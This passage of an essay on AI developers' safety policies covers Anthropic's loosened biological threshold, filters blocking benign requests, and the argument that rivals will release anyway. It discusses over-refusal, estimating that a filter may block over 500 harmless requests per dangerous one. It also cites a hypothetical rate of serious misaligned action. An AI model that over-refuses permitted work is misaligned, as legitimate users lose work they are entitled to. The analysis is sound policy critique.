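Critics who think the standards are too loose often point out that companies can change them. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons used to cover a system that could "significantly help" dangerous groups. The Next Web reports that it now covers only a system that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its systems may already provide significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to adjust a threshold once a seemingly harmless system has crossed it. He thinks companies should honour such thresholds anyway, because commitments made in advance are otherwise worth little. He also concedes that companies would not adopt strict rules if they could never relax them.

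A developer can also choose safeguards cautiously and then fail to apply them. Anthropic labelled some of its contractors' conversations as internal use and so ran them without biological filters for almost a year. These conversations involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges.

The argument that the standards are too strict is based on the harmless work they prevent. Anthropic acknowledges that the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5.1 block some benign requests. Such errors are hard to avoid when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of the dangerous requests but wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. This filter would block more than 500 harmless requests for every dangerous one it stops. A risk report about catastrophes does not cover harms such as a biologist losing a day's work to the filter.

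Anthropic tries to keep its caution from blocking legitimate use. It says the new filters make fewer mistakes than those on Claude Fable 5 did at launch, and it gives vetted organisations a version with fewer restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites the biological safeguards as evidence that the company accepts commercial losses for safety. That shows the caution is sincere, but not that it is set at the right level. The level would be easier to judge if developers published how many harmless requests they block for each dangerous one.

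### Rivals will release anyway

Developers also defend taking risks by pointing to their competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a system that posed a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The company had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. To use this exception, OpenAI would have to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and conclude that its release would not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

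Anthropic (2026) also cited competition as a reason for its rewrite in February, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised the company for abandoning its promise to slow down or stop when it cannot show that the risk is acceptable. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei defends Anthropic's broader strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible development is possible and so raises standards across the industry. He says this works much better if the company is at the frontier.

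By this argument, even a system that does more harm than good can be worth releasing if a rival would otherwise release a worse one. In the running example, a system with a 3% rate of serious misaligned action loses 0.5 per task, but a rival's system with a 6% rate would lose 2. The fear that rivals will release can be self-fulfilling, since each developer may release only because it expects the others to.

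A developer can also affect how soon its rivals have such systems. In its August report, Anthropic accepts that it speeds up its rivals. Other companies train systems on Claude's outputs, use Claude in their own development, and learn from Anthropic's research, and Anthropic's success attracts investment to the whole industry. If a release brings a dangerous rival system six months sooner, the harm done in those months counts against the release.

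OpenAI's exception is easier to check than Anthropic's general argument because it applies only after a rival has released a comparable system. A developer that releases first because it expects others to follow might never learn whether they would have released a similar system anyway, since its own release may influence them.
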